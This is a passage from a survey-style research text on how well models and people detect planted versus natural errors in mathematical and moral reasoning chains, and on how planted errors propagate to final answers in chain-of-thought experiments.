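| PRMBench | Planted by GPT-4o | 6,216 solutions | Every step, with 10% checked by people | Gemini 2.0 Thinking: 69 | 46 |

Gemini's score of 69 on PRMBench's planted errors can't be compared directly with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 65% on VerifierBench's natural ones. A verifier that does nothing scores 46 on PRMBench, while VerifierBench requires a correct explanation and uses proofs that researchers selected for difficulty.

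### From planted errors to natural ones

People who plant errors usually care about natural ones, and want to infer that a verifier that finds 70% of planted errors will find about 70% of the errors that models make by themselves. This inference assumes that the planted errors are of the same kinds as the natural ones, are equally subtle, occur in the same places, and aren't given away by traces of the editing.

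A formula makes the premise about kinds easiest to see. Let pₖ be the share of natural errors that belong to kind k, and rₖ the share of those that the verifier detects. The verifier's detection rate on natural errors is the sum of pₖrₖ over all kinds. A test on planted errors measures the sum of qₖsₖ, where qₖ and sₖ are the corresponding shares for planted errors. The two sums are equal if qₖ = pₖ and sₖ = rₖ for every kind. The other three premises give reason to believe that sₖ = rₖ.

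If planted and natural errors differ only in how common each kind is, a researcher who knows the natural mix can correct a verifier's detection rate without planting new errors. Suppose a verifier finds 80% of calculation errors and 40% of omissions. On a planted set with equal numbers of each, it finds 60%. If one fifth of natural errors are calculation errors and four fifths are omissions, it would find 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48% of them.

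Reweighting cannot make up for a kind of error that nobody planted, and some natural kinds are hard to plant in a single step. *AdvancedMathBench* classifies the 94 proofs that GPT-5.5 failed to complete correctly. In 41 of them, the model had misread the problem or pursued the wrong objective. Such an error shapes the whole proof, so changing one line of a correct proof cannot easily reproduce it. The weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B failed more often through faulty reasoning within the proof (81 of 177 cases), which is closer to planted errors. Reweighting is therefore more likely to work for weak solvers than for strong ones, and the natural mix of errors it needs to match depends on which model wrote the proofs.

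Existing comparisons disagree on whether planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. Mukherjee and colleagues found them easier for GPT-4o, while McAleese and colleagues found inserted bugs harder for people. Pandit and colleagues avoided planting errors, arguing that inserted errors may not represent the ones models make.

It is reasonable to expect natural errors to be harder to catch, at least for models, because the solver was trying to be right and still missed them, whereas a planter knows that the step is false. But natural errors also vary in difficulty. The three models that wrote the solutions in Hard2Verify also served as verifiers, and all three found Claude Sonnet 4's errors easiest to catch. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worst on Gemini's. Gemini's errors may just be more subtle, since GPT-5 had trouble with them too, so Gemini's poor performance on its own errors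 does not necessarily indicate a blind spot.

Detection also depends on the surrounding text. In a September 2026 study, frontier models acting as judges missed planted errors more often in research-level texts than in Olympiad proofs. A detection rate measured on competition problems is therefore a poor guide to detection in research papers, even if the planted errors are realistic.

Position is the easiest feature of natural errors to match, because whoever plants an error chooses the step. In PRMBench, faulty steps are most common at step 5 and gradually become rarer after that. Solutions in Hard2Verify also tend to begin well and go wrong after a few steps. Song and colleagues found that the general-purpose commercial models did about equally well at all positions, while some process reward models, including Math-Shepherd-7B, did better on later errors. A planted set with unusually late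 errors would overstate how well such a model detects errors.

Srivatsa and colleagues found signs that position matters for general-purpose models too. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model would locate a given natural error. The error's relative position accounted for 13.1% of the classifier's total feature importance, the type of error for 7.2%, and whether the model could solve the problem for only 1.1%. These figures show how much the classifier used each feature, not why the models failed, but they are a reason to match planted and natural errors on position and type before comparing them.

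Datasets matched on the position of the first error can still differ in how many steps are wrong overall. In Hard2Verify, 42% of all steps are wrong, compared with about 16% in PRMBench. The difference comes partly from Hard2Verify's strict rule for inherited errors and partly from its harder problems. When more steps are wrong, a reader has more chances to notice that a chain contains an error, but not necessarily to find where it began.

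There is little evidence that inserting the errors left no traces of editing. Song and colleagues' volunteers checked whether each modification was correct and whether it differed from the original. Neither check tested whether the new step stands out in style. GPT-4o wrote the faulty steps into solutions it had not written, so the style may change at those steps. If verifiers detect this change, their scores on planted errors will be too high. Natural errors cannot have this problem because the same writer produced the whole chain without interruption.

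The argument also assumes that the verifier behaves the same way in the test and in use. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on natural errors by giving models three sets of grading instructions for the same olympiad-level proofs. A strict step-by-step prompt brought missed errors close to zero for most models but also made them reject many correct proofs. GPT-5.2's average accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs dropped by 27.3%. These results show that the detection rate depends on the instructions as well as the model.

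### What happens when the same verifiers take both tests

Work by Song, Pandit, Pisano and their colleagues provides scores for several process reward models on both planted and natural errors. These scores allow a rough check of the whole argument.

| Model | PRMBench (planted) | ProcessBench (natural) | Hard2Verify, first error (natural) | Hard2Verify, every step (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
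| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 78.3 | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.5 | 32.5 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 | 8.4 | 34.1 |

The two 7-billion-parameter models score almost the same on PRMBench, which uses planted errors, but differ by 31 points on ProcessBench, which uses natural errors. Predictions based on PRMBench would therefore have been badly wrong about one model's score on natural errors.

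Planted errors may explain some of the discrepancy, but a good part of it probably comes from the task and the scoring. PRMBench requires models to judge every step, while ProcessBench requires them to find the first error. On Hard2Verify, where the errors are natural for both tasks, the gap between the same two models is 24 points when they find the first error and 8 points when they judge every step.

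The planted test ranked the three models in the same order as both first-error tests. With only three models, each match had a one in six probability of happening by chance, so this is weak support for using planted errors to rank verifiers.

Training results give some indirect support for the link between artificial and natural errors. Pisano and Navigli generated about a million steps from planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which software can determine whether each move is illegal, leads to a dead end or brings the goal closer. Adding these steps to the Math-Shepherd training data raised a model's average on ProcessBench from 30.4% to 44.0%. For a model trained on PRM800K, which already has human labels, the average rose only from 60.6% to 62.9%. Verifiers can evidently learn something from artificial wrong moves that helps with natural mathematical errors, but this does not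 mean they detect both kinds of error at the same rate.

A researcher who needs the detection rate on natural errors can estimate it from a small sample. Experts label the first wrong step in solutions from the model of interest, and the researcher runs the verifier with the same instructions on these solutions and on the planted set. With 100 natural errors and a detection rate near 60%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gap as large as the 21 points that Mukherjee and colleagues found between planted and natural errors. The large planted set remains useful for comparing kinds of error that are too rare in the natural sample.

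## How well people find a wrong step

There is much less evidence about human readers than about models. People scored 83.8 on PRMBench, but that figure combines their performance on correct and faulty steps. The largest experiment with separate rates for the two used moral arguments instead of mathematics. For decades, researchers in mathematics education have had people judge flawed proofs, but the groups were small and the errors were mostly natural rather than inserted.

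### An experiment with 800 readers

Park and colleagues recruited their 800 readers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person saw one picture with a short description, a model's reasoning chain about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally wrong. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements. Readers took a median of 6.8 minutes, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under a minute.

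The 400 scenarios came from MORALISE, a dataset in which annotators had labelled each scenario acceptable or unacceptable. Every scenario appeared once with the MORALISE verdict and once with the opposite one. GPT-4V wrote clean chains, which GPT-5.2 and two annotators screened for errors. The researchers left some of these chains alone and planted one error in each of the others:

- *Omission:* they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the join.
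- *Contradiction:* they rewrote a sentence to deny its main claim, so that it conflicted with an earlier one.
- *Fabrication:* they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the text.

Two annotators checked 120 of the altered chains. They found the intended error in 95.8% and an additional, unintended one in 3.3%.

The table gives the share of people who said that the reasoning contained an error.

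| Chain | All readers | Verdict agrees with MORALISE | Verdict disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Fabrication | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Readers of clean chains were far more likely to report an error when the verdict disagreed with the MORALISE label. Some of them probably took a verdict they disliked as evidence of bad reasoning. In mathematics, a false conclusion from true premises does mean that a step is wrong. But disagreement with a MORALISE label doesn't guarantee a wrong step, because the labels only record what the annotators thought.

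The clean chains also allow a rough estimate of how many people noticed the planted error. Let y be the share who report an error in a flawed chain, f the share who report one in a clean chain, and d the share who notice the planted error. If people who miss it say yes as often as readers of clean chains do, then y = d + (1 − d)f, and so

d = (y − f)/(1 − f).

This gives 28% for omissions, 63% for contradictions and 60% for fabrications. For omissions the estimate is almost the same whether the verdict agrees with MORALISE (28%) or not (29%), but for contradictions it is 53% when the verdict agrees and 75% when it doesn't. Perhaps people who disliked a verdict searched harder and found more of the errors on the page, though no more of the missing sentences. However, this explanation depends heavily on the assumption about guessing, because simply subtracting the clean rate gives almost the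 same result for contradictions in both cases (51 and 55 points).

Missed errors also had almost no effect on trust. Readers of flawed chains who reported no error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7 on average, close to the 3.23 from readers of clean chains. Readers who reported an error in a flawed chain gave an average of 1.99.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the chains, wording them in a hedged way ("might", "seems"), neutrally, or confidently ("definitely", "it is evident that"). The share of people who reported an error was 50.4% for hedged chains, 47.0% for neutral ones and 40.5% for confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed. They conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize the chains less, especially when the error is an omission.

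These averages seem to include the clean chains, because the three flawed types alone average 58%. The confident tone may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections. If both fell equally, confident wording made people less willing to object, but not necessarily worse at telling sound reasoning from unsound.

### Telling a reader what to look for

Park and colleagues also gave the chains to six models that can read images. When asked the same question as people, the models caught 30–68% of the omissions, 70–94% of the contradictions and 50–88% of the fabrications. Asking again helped little with omissions. In a test with five attempts per chain, only 42% of the omissions were caught at least once.

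Changing the instructions helped much more:

| Instructions to the model | False alarms on clean chains | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Fabrications caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is an error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| The same, with definitions of the three types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also check for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Under the plain question, the model objected to 31% of the chains with omissions and 20% of the clean ones, so it barely distinguished them. Adding the definitions raised the detection rate for omissions by 48 points without adding false alarms. Telling the model to look for a missing premise raised it another 11 points, but the model then rejected half of the clean chains and missed more of the other errors.

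Park and colleagues point out that this remedy is somewhat circular. Whoever writes the instructions has to suspect the right type of error in advance, and the errors that most need catching may be ones nobody expected. Park and colleagues did not vary the instructions for human readers, so it is unclear whether a list of definitions would help them as much.

### Students and mathematicians judge short proofs

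Textbooks for first courses on proof often include planted errors. They print a "proof" with one mistake, and the student has to find it or give the proof a grade. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, wanted to see how students handled something messier. They interviewed eight undergraduates, all taking such a course, about four arguments that earlier students had written. Each argument was supposed to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3:

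- *Many errors.* The argument splits into odd and even cases, which have nothing to do with multiples of 3, and uses n for two different numbers in one equation.
- *Valid.* The argument shows that if n is 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, then n² is not a multiple of 3.
- *Gap.* The argument goes from n·n = 3x straight to "3 divides n", which is the theorem itself.
- *Converse.* The argument supposes that n² is a multiple of 3 and immediately writes n = 3m, which assumes the conclusion.

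Selden and Selden report that 15 of the students' 32 initial judgements were correct (46%, by their figure), which they compare to chance. By the end, 26 were correct (81%). Nearly all the improvement came from students making up their minds, as "unsure" answers fell from nine to zero while wrong answers fell only from eight to six. Students committed to an answer in 23 of the initial judgements and were right in 15 of those, which is somewhat better than the comparison with chance suggests. The interviewer, who taught the course, asked questions along the way and did not accept "unsure" at the end, so the final score does not measure unaided reading.

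Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, gave the same four arguments and two new ones to 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University in England. One new argument derives the integral of 1/x by taking a limit. The other is a flawed proof that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1. It is the closest of the six to a chain with a single planted error, since eight of its nine lines are sound. The false line is the claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3.

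The theorem about primes is true, so a reader cannot detect the error from the conclusion. The false line is also easy to confuse with the true statement that a number that leaves remainder 3 must have a prime factor that leaves remainder 3. That statement is true because a product of primes that all leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1.

The table shows how many people rejected each argument.

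| Argument | Selden and Selden's students, first judgement (of 8) | The same students, at the end (of 8) | Loughborough students (of 18) | Mathematicians (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many errors | 4 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Valid | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Gap | 4 | 6 | 14 | 7 |
| Converse | 2 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Integral of 1/x | – | – | 7 | 6 |
| Primes | – | – | 10 | 12 |

Every mathematician rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes. The Loughborough students rejected these in 26 of 54 judgements, or 48%.

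The mathematicians disagreed about the other three. Five rejected the argument that Selden and Selden consider valid. One said it had most of the ingredients of a proof, but in the wrong order and with too little explanation. They were evenly split on the integral, and some who commented on it worried about unstated assumptions, such as how the writer was defining the exponential function and the logarithm. Inglis and Alcock think such splits could arise either because some mathematicians spotted a problem that others missed, or because mathematicians have different standards for what a proof must spell out. Discussion would help show which explanation is right, because people who had only overlooked something should quickly change their minds.

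Different standards seem to better explain the disagreement over the valid argument, because the complaint was about its presentation, not a false step. They would also fit an earlier study by Weber (2008), *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*. Inglis and Alcock report that the eight mathematicians in that study were unanimous on only two of the same four arguments. Even with a marking scheme, the experts on Trojan-Bench initially gave the same grade to only 58% of the solutions.

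### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Counting rejections overstates how many readers found the flaw. Seven of Selden and Selden's eight students eventually rejected the converse argument, but only two said that it proved the converse instead of the theorem. Those two were the only students who had proved the theorem earlier in the interview.

Another student, KC, first accepted the converse argument, then rejected it because its last line was about m when it should have been about n. That is a fault, but the first wrong step is the second line, which introduces n = 3m without explanation. KC noticed this only after the interviewer asked where m had come from. On a yes-or-no question about whether the argument was valid, she would have received full marks before she found that step.

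A third student, MM, relied on whether an argument made sense to her. She correctly rejected the argument with the gap because she didn't understand its reasoning, but wrongly accepted the converse argument because it was the easiest to understand.

Errors can also draw attention away from the flaw that matters. In the argument with many errors, one line contains four mistakes that make no difference, because the next line only repeats something the writer had already assumed. Most of the students spent a long time trying to decipher the faulty line, and few noticed that it was irrelevant.

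Inglis and Alcock recorded each participant's verdict but did not require a reason, though several mathematicians volunteered one. The results therefore don't show how many of the ten students who rejected the argument about primes had found its false line.

### Three ways to fail

A reader who misses a planted error may have skipped the step, checked it and accepted it, or rejected the chain for another reason.

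Selden and Selden distinguish agreeing with a step from passively reading it. They count passive reading as a mistake even when the step is correct, because the reader has not tested it. Mathematicians sometimes have a reason not to check, since they may rely on the authority of others who have read the proof (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011, *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*).

Asking people whether they checked a proof is not much use. Selden and Selden's students said they checked proofs carefully, step by step, but their judgements did not reflect this. Mathematicians can be wrong about their own reading too. Some in Weber's study said they skim a proof for its structure before going into detail, but the mathematicians whose eye movements Inglis and Alcock tracked took, on average, half of their reading time to reach the last line. One of them said afterwards that she typically scans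 a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements did not match this.

Eye movements are better evidence of checking, but they are still indirect because they show where someone looked, not what they concluded. The mathematicians looked from one line to another about 50% more often than the students, mostly between neighbouring lines, as a reader would do to check whether one line follows from the last. The two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, and the mathematicians 45%.

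People can check an argument and still accept its errors. Weber's mathematicians sometimes tested steps with examples, but a false step can pass such a test. The false line about primes holds for 5, 13, 17 and 25 but fails for 9 and 21. One of Selden and Selden's students, JB, spent 15 minutes on the argument with many errors and then accepted it, apart from a problem with notation.

A reader may reject a flawed argument for a reason other than its actual error. MM's verdict on the gap is an example, as are many of the false alarms in Park and colleagues' experiment. This failure is the easiest to overlook because a yes-or-no test counts it as a success.

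### Asking for a location and an explanation

Suppose step 2 of the running example reads x² − 2x + 3 = 0, and the later steps follow from it to the conclusion that there is no real solution. Four readers might respond like this:

| Verdict | Location | Explanation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | None | Cannot say how step 2 follows from step 1 | Did not check the step |
| No error | None | "Subtracting 2x + 3 from x² leaves x² − 2x + 3" | Checked it and accepted it |
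| Error | Step 4 | "A quadratic always has real solutions" | Rejected the chain for another reason |
| Error | Step 2 | "The 3 should have a minus sign" | Found the planted error |

The verdict alone sorts these four readers into two pairs, with the third and fourth together. The step each one names distinguishes those two. The explanation is still needed, because a reader who picks one of six steps at random will be right one time in six, and a reader may object to step 2 for a bad reason, such as its layout.

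Readers who say "no error" have no location to give, so the researcher needs to ask them something else. One way is to record their verdict and then ask them to justify two or three steps, including the corrupted one, since asking about that step alone would give it away. The researcher must also keep the original verdict even if a reader changes it, because Selden and Selden's interviews suggest that questions alone can lead people to reconsider. This method probably undercounts readers who never checked the corrupted step, because some of them will invent a justification when asked.

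The remedy depends on why the rater made the mistake. More time may help a rater who skips steps, but one who believes a false rule needs to learn the right one, and one who objects to style needs a clearer standard.

### What to tell raters, and why to include clean chains

Raters form expectations about how common errors are, even if nobody tells them the error rate. Selden and Selden's students knew that other students had written the arguments. Inglis and Alcock introduced their last two arguments as submissions to a popular mathematics journal, which might make a reader more trusting. The study description in Park and colleagues' paper names all four kinds of chain, so an attentive participant could have guessed that most chains were flawed.

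How common readers expect errors to be should affect how readily they object. Park and colleagues' readers flagged 69% of chains with contradictions and 15.5% of clean ones. At those rates, 82% of objections are justified if half of all chains are flawed, but only 19% are if one chain in twenty is flawed. Readers who expect few errors therefore have good reason to want stronger evidence before objecting, and will probably raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. A test in which half the chains are corrupted may overstate how many errors the same people would catch in routine work.

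If the researcher knows how common errors are in the real task, the simplest solution is to use that rate in the test and tell the raters what it is. This takes many chains if errors are rare. The researcher can use fewer chains by showing two groups the same ones, telling one group only that some are correct and some are not, and the other that errors are rare. Errors must then be rare in the larger set the chains come from, or the researcher is deceiving the second group. In either design, the researcher should not tell raters that every chain contains an error, because they would then only have to choose the most suspicious step.

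The Loughborough results show that a test without clean chains can be misleading. The students rejected the clearly flawed arguments 48% of the time and the valid argument 39% of the time, so they may have been barely able to tell the difference. Without the valid argument, the 48% would have suggested that they found about half of the errors. The mathematicians rejected the clearly flawed arguments every time and the valid one 42% of the time, a much larger gap. These comparisons are rough because there was only one valid argument, and some mathematicians disliked its presentation.

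A corrupted chain's original version is a better control, because the two have the same problem, length and style. Different people should read the two versions, since anyone who has seen both can find the error by comparing them. Raters should explain their objections to clean chains too. If several raters independently give the same reason for rejecting the same step, the chain may contain a real error.

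## Whether a planted error reaches the final answer

A reader who overlooks a wrong step may approve a bad proof, and a model that has to continue from that step may build on the error. To measure the second effect, a researcher corrupts one step, has a model finish the chain, and checks the final answer.

The *propagation rate* is the share of problems that the model gets wrong after the corruption, among those it solves with the intact chain. If S is the set of problems it solves with the intact chain and W is the set it gets wrong after the corruption, then

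propagation rate = |S ∩ W| / |S|.

If a model solves 80 of 100 problems with intact chains, and gets 20 of those 80 wrong once an error is planted, its propagation rate is 25%. The 20 problems it failed with intact chains are excluded because the planted error did not cause those failures.

Many papers report the fall in accuracy instead. Let a be the accuracy with intact chains, r the propagation rate, and g the share of previously failed problems that the model happens to solve after the corruption. Accuracy then falls by

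ar − (1 − a)g.

With a = 0.8, r = 0.25 and g = 0.2, accuracy falls by 16 percentage points, although the error spoiled a quarter of the solved problems. The fall in accuracy equals the share of solved problems spoiled when every intact chain leads to a correct answer.

### Two errors traced to the end

Suppose a model receives the running example up to step 2, which now reads x² − 2x + 3 = 0. If it continues from this equation, it concludes there is no real solution. Suppose instead that steps 1 to 4 are intact and step 5 reads "squaring never changes the solutions, so both values hold". If the model accepts this, step 6 gives the answer {3, −1}.

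Both answers are wrong, but {3, −1} contains the correct value, so a scoring program might accept it unless the program compares the whole solution set.

The model can also recover from either error. It has four steps left to do so after the sign error, but only one after the invalid inference, which also replaces the check that would have removed −1.

### The basic experiment

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran the experiment that most later studies adapt. A model with 175 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions from eight tasks. A second model rewrote one sentence of that reasoning to contain a mistake. The first model then rewrote everything after that sentence and answered again, and the researchers checked whether its answer had changed.

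In one question, 30% of a population own at least one television, and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues observed that the model often picked the option closest to its result, but here the correct option, 7.2%, was slightly closer. If the model had picked the closest option, it would have answered correctly despite following the error, so multiple-choice questions can hide propagation.

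For each task, Lanham and colleagues plotted the share of unchanged answers against the position of the planted mistake and measured the area above the curve, which is roughly the average share of answers that changed. It was 0.52 for AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, 0.21 for MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and 0.07 for ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. Without writing any reasoning, the model answered 96% of the ARC Easy questions correctly, compared with 28% of the AQuA questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied more on written reasoning when it had trouble doing the task without it.

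These figures compare the two answers with each other, not with the answer key, so they are not propagation rates. Even with intact reasoning, the model got 57% of the AQuA questions wrong, so some changes replaced a wrong answer with another wrong answer or with the correct one. The model also sampled its continuations at random, so some answers would have changed without an inserted mistake. On the other hand, the second model produced a plausible mistake "at least 80%" of the time, so some edits may have been harmless.

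Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, removed much of this uncertainty. They started from word problems that a model had answered correctly with valid reasoning, 300 for each model and dataset. A program usually altered one number by adding or subtracting one, two or three, and people checked that the altered number would lead to a wrong answer if the model followed it. The model then continued from there. A correct answer therefore means that the model recovered from the error, and the share of wrong answers is the propagation rate.

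GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered more often when the program raised a number by 101 than when it raised it by 1. They also recovered more often after Yee and colleagues replaced ten random non-digit characters in the text before the error. The researchers had predicted this because they thought visible typos would raise the probability a model assigns to other mistakes. An explicit instruction to notice and fix mistakes had less effect. It helped GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus slightly and had no detectable effect on Llama 3.

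GPT-4 recovered most often from a miscopied number, less often from a miscalculated one, and least often when the same wrong result appeared twice. In the running example, writing 2x + 5 = x² in step 1 is a copying error, which the model can fix by looking back at the problem. The wrong sign in step 2 is a calculation error, so the model has to redo the subtraction. If step 3 repeats the wrong sign, two lines support it. Corrupting a step together with its first consequence should therefore make the error propagate more often than corrupting the step alone.

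Yee and colleagues also separated recoveries in which the model acknowledged the error from silent ones. With larger errors, GPT-4 acknowledged the error more often and recovered silently less often, while Claude 3 Opus's additional recoveries were mostly silent.

### A flawed first step

*Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called Perturbed-MATH-100. For each of 100 competition problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote a first step with one subtle error, and the researchers placed it at the start of the tested model's own answer. One such step gives the interior angle of a regular n-sided polygon as 180n/(n − 2) degrees, with the fraction upside down. For the seven-sided polygon in the problem, the formula yields 252°, which is impossible because the interior angles of a regular polygon are less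 than 180°.

The open model Qwen3-4B solved 20% of these problems without further training, 19% after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, and 24% after reinforcement learning on a mixture of clean and flawed starts. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so even the advantage of mixed training is tentative. The drop after ordinary training was one problem in 100, which is weak support for Amjith and colleagues' conclusion that such training can make a model more susceptible to misleading steps.

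The test includes problems the model could not solve even without a planted error, so an accuracy of 19% does not mean 81% of the errors propagated. Both trained models solved 41% of a set of 100 ordinary problems. If the two sets contain the same problems, the propagation rate is at least (41 − 19)/41, or 54%, after ordinary training and at least (41 − 24)/41, or 41%, after mixed training. These are minimums because a model may have solved some problems only when given the flawed start.

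### Seven interventions on reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length recover much more often. Von Recum and colleagues interrupted the reasoning chains of nine open reasoning models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They used 600 competition problems that all the models had solved, along with smaller sets of science and logic problems. Each model then continued its own altered chain eight times.

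The seven interventions were:

- a correct step by another model
- a paraphrase of the whole chain so far
- random characters inserted into a step
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong reasoning step
- a false mathematical fact
- the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic

Only the wrong step and the false fact are planted errors. The others help show whether an error does more harm than any other interruption.

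Most models recovered almost perfectly from most interventions. Earlier interventions did more damage, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. Paraphrasing generally reduced accuracy the most, although it added no error. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to a loss of doubt. Sentences expressing doubt about the preceding reasoning ("wait", "let me check") made up about 15% of sentences in untouched chains, but only about 8% after a paraphrase.

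Recovery also took extra text. A wrong step lengthened the chains of eight models by 9% to 32% on average. The chains of the ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, grew almost fivefold, but they grew just as much after a correct step written by another model, so the growth can't be attributed to the error.

Recovery seems to depend mainly on which model continues the chain. When QwQ-32B took over altered chains begun by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it recovered on 97% of the problems. When the small model took over QwQ-32B's chains, it recovered on 67%, hardly more than the 65% on its own chains.

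The near-perfect scores do not establish that propagation rates are near zero. A problem counted as a recovery if at least five of the eight continuations were correct, so a model could score perfectly with up to 37.5% of its continuations wrong. The problems were also probably easy for the larger models, since even the smallest model could solve them.

Some of the supposedly wrong steps may also have been right. In the paper's example, placing a 5 before a two-digit number N gives a number that is 12 less than 9N. The inserted "wrong" step is that the new number, 500 + N, is 12 less than 9N, which is true and leads directly to the solution N = 64. A model that accepts this step has not recovered from an error, though one example is not enough to tell how common such steps were.

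### Propagation on easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether error propagation depends on how hard the task is. They took chains that had led a model to the correct answer, altered one step, cut off everything after it and had the model continue. They sorted the continuations into three groups. In a *bypass*, the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the error. In a *correction*, it points out the error and recovers. In a *propagation*, it follows the error to a wrong answer.

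The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Task | Accuracy before any edit | Bypass | Correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B, which was less accurate on all three tasks, had propagation rates of 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had rates of 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%, although it was less accurate than Gemma on every task. Training in long reasoning seems to protect against planted errors even when it doesn't make a model more accurate, but the comparison is rough because this model's chains were selected by a different rule.

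The division between bypass and correction is unreliable. A language model sorted the continuations, and changing its instructions raised the share of recoveries labelled as bypass from 4% to 89%. Propagation is easier to recognise because it requires a wrong final answer. Two people labelled 500 continuations and agreed every time on whether the error had propagated.

The human labels also revealed a scoring fault on BIG-Bench Hard, where some answers are words or letters and the scoring had marked correct ones as wrong. In a random part of the sample, people found propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard continuations, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found it in 15% of the MMLU continuations and in none of the GSM8K ones. The order of the tasks stays the same, but the gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard is much smaller than in the table.

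The kind of edit also differed between tasks. The GSM8K chains had altered numbers or operators, while the others had textual errors, such as a confident assertion that a wrong option was correct. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations:

| Edit | GSM8K | Multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Textual | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both numerical and textual errors propagated more often on the harder task. In a statistical model fitted to all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8%. The kind of edit still made a large difference in hard arithmetic, where numerical errors propagated more than three times as often as textual ones. Only 939 of the continuations had numerical errors in hard arithmetic, so they had little weight in the total.

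The best evidence that difficulty affects propagation comes from within MMLU, where all questions have four options and received the same kinds of edit. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Some of the failures may still come from the interruption rather than the error, because when a model barely solves a problem, any change to its chain, even a harmless rewording, might lead it to a wrong answer.

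### Early errors or late ones

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, report that later errors do more harm than early ones, even though fewer steps depend on them. They altered numbers or operators in correct GSM8K solutions and had Qwen2.5-7B resume from the altered step. For numerical errors in four-step solutions, accuracy fell by 14.64 points after an error at step 2, 29.56 at step 3 and 51.69 at step 4. They suggest that a model becomes committed to its line of reasoning and loses the ability to correct itself.

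Those figures are drops from a baseline of 95.75%, the model's ordinary accuracy on such problems. If all the altered solutions were originally correct, as the method describes, the baseline should be 100%, and the propagation rates are 18.9%, 33.8% and 55.9%. More seriously, an appendix to the same paper gives nearly equal drops for numerical errors at steps 2, 3 and 4 (59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 points). These cannot describe the same measurement as the main results, so the size of the late effect is uncertain.

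In other experiments, early disruptions did more harm than later ones. Jia and Mu found that Gemma's propagation rate was 33.5% for errors a quarter of the way through a chain, 27.4% halfway through and 22.5% three quarters of the way through. The reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested also did worse after early interruptions.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured confidence instead of final answers. They corrupted one step, removed everything after it and calculated the model's margin m, which is the score it assigns to the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong one. The effect of the step is

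100 × (m_clean − m_corrupt) / |m_clean|.

Across three models and three tasks, the effect peaked between 70% and 85% of the way through the chain. On GSM8K, the peak was at about step 5 of 6. Removing the later steps may itself reduce confidence, so the measure does not isolate the error's effect.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because "late" means different things in them. Step 4 of a four-step solution usually calculates the answer, so an error there affects the answer directly. In a long chain, a reasoning model may have found the answer well before the 90% point and spent the rest checking it, in which case an error at that point contradicts a result the model has already written.

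### When the last line gives the answer

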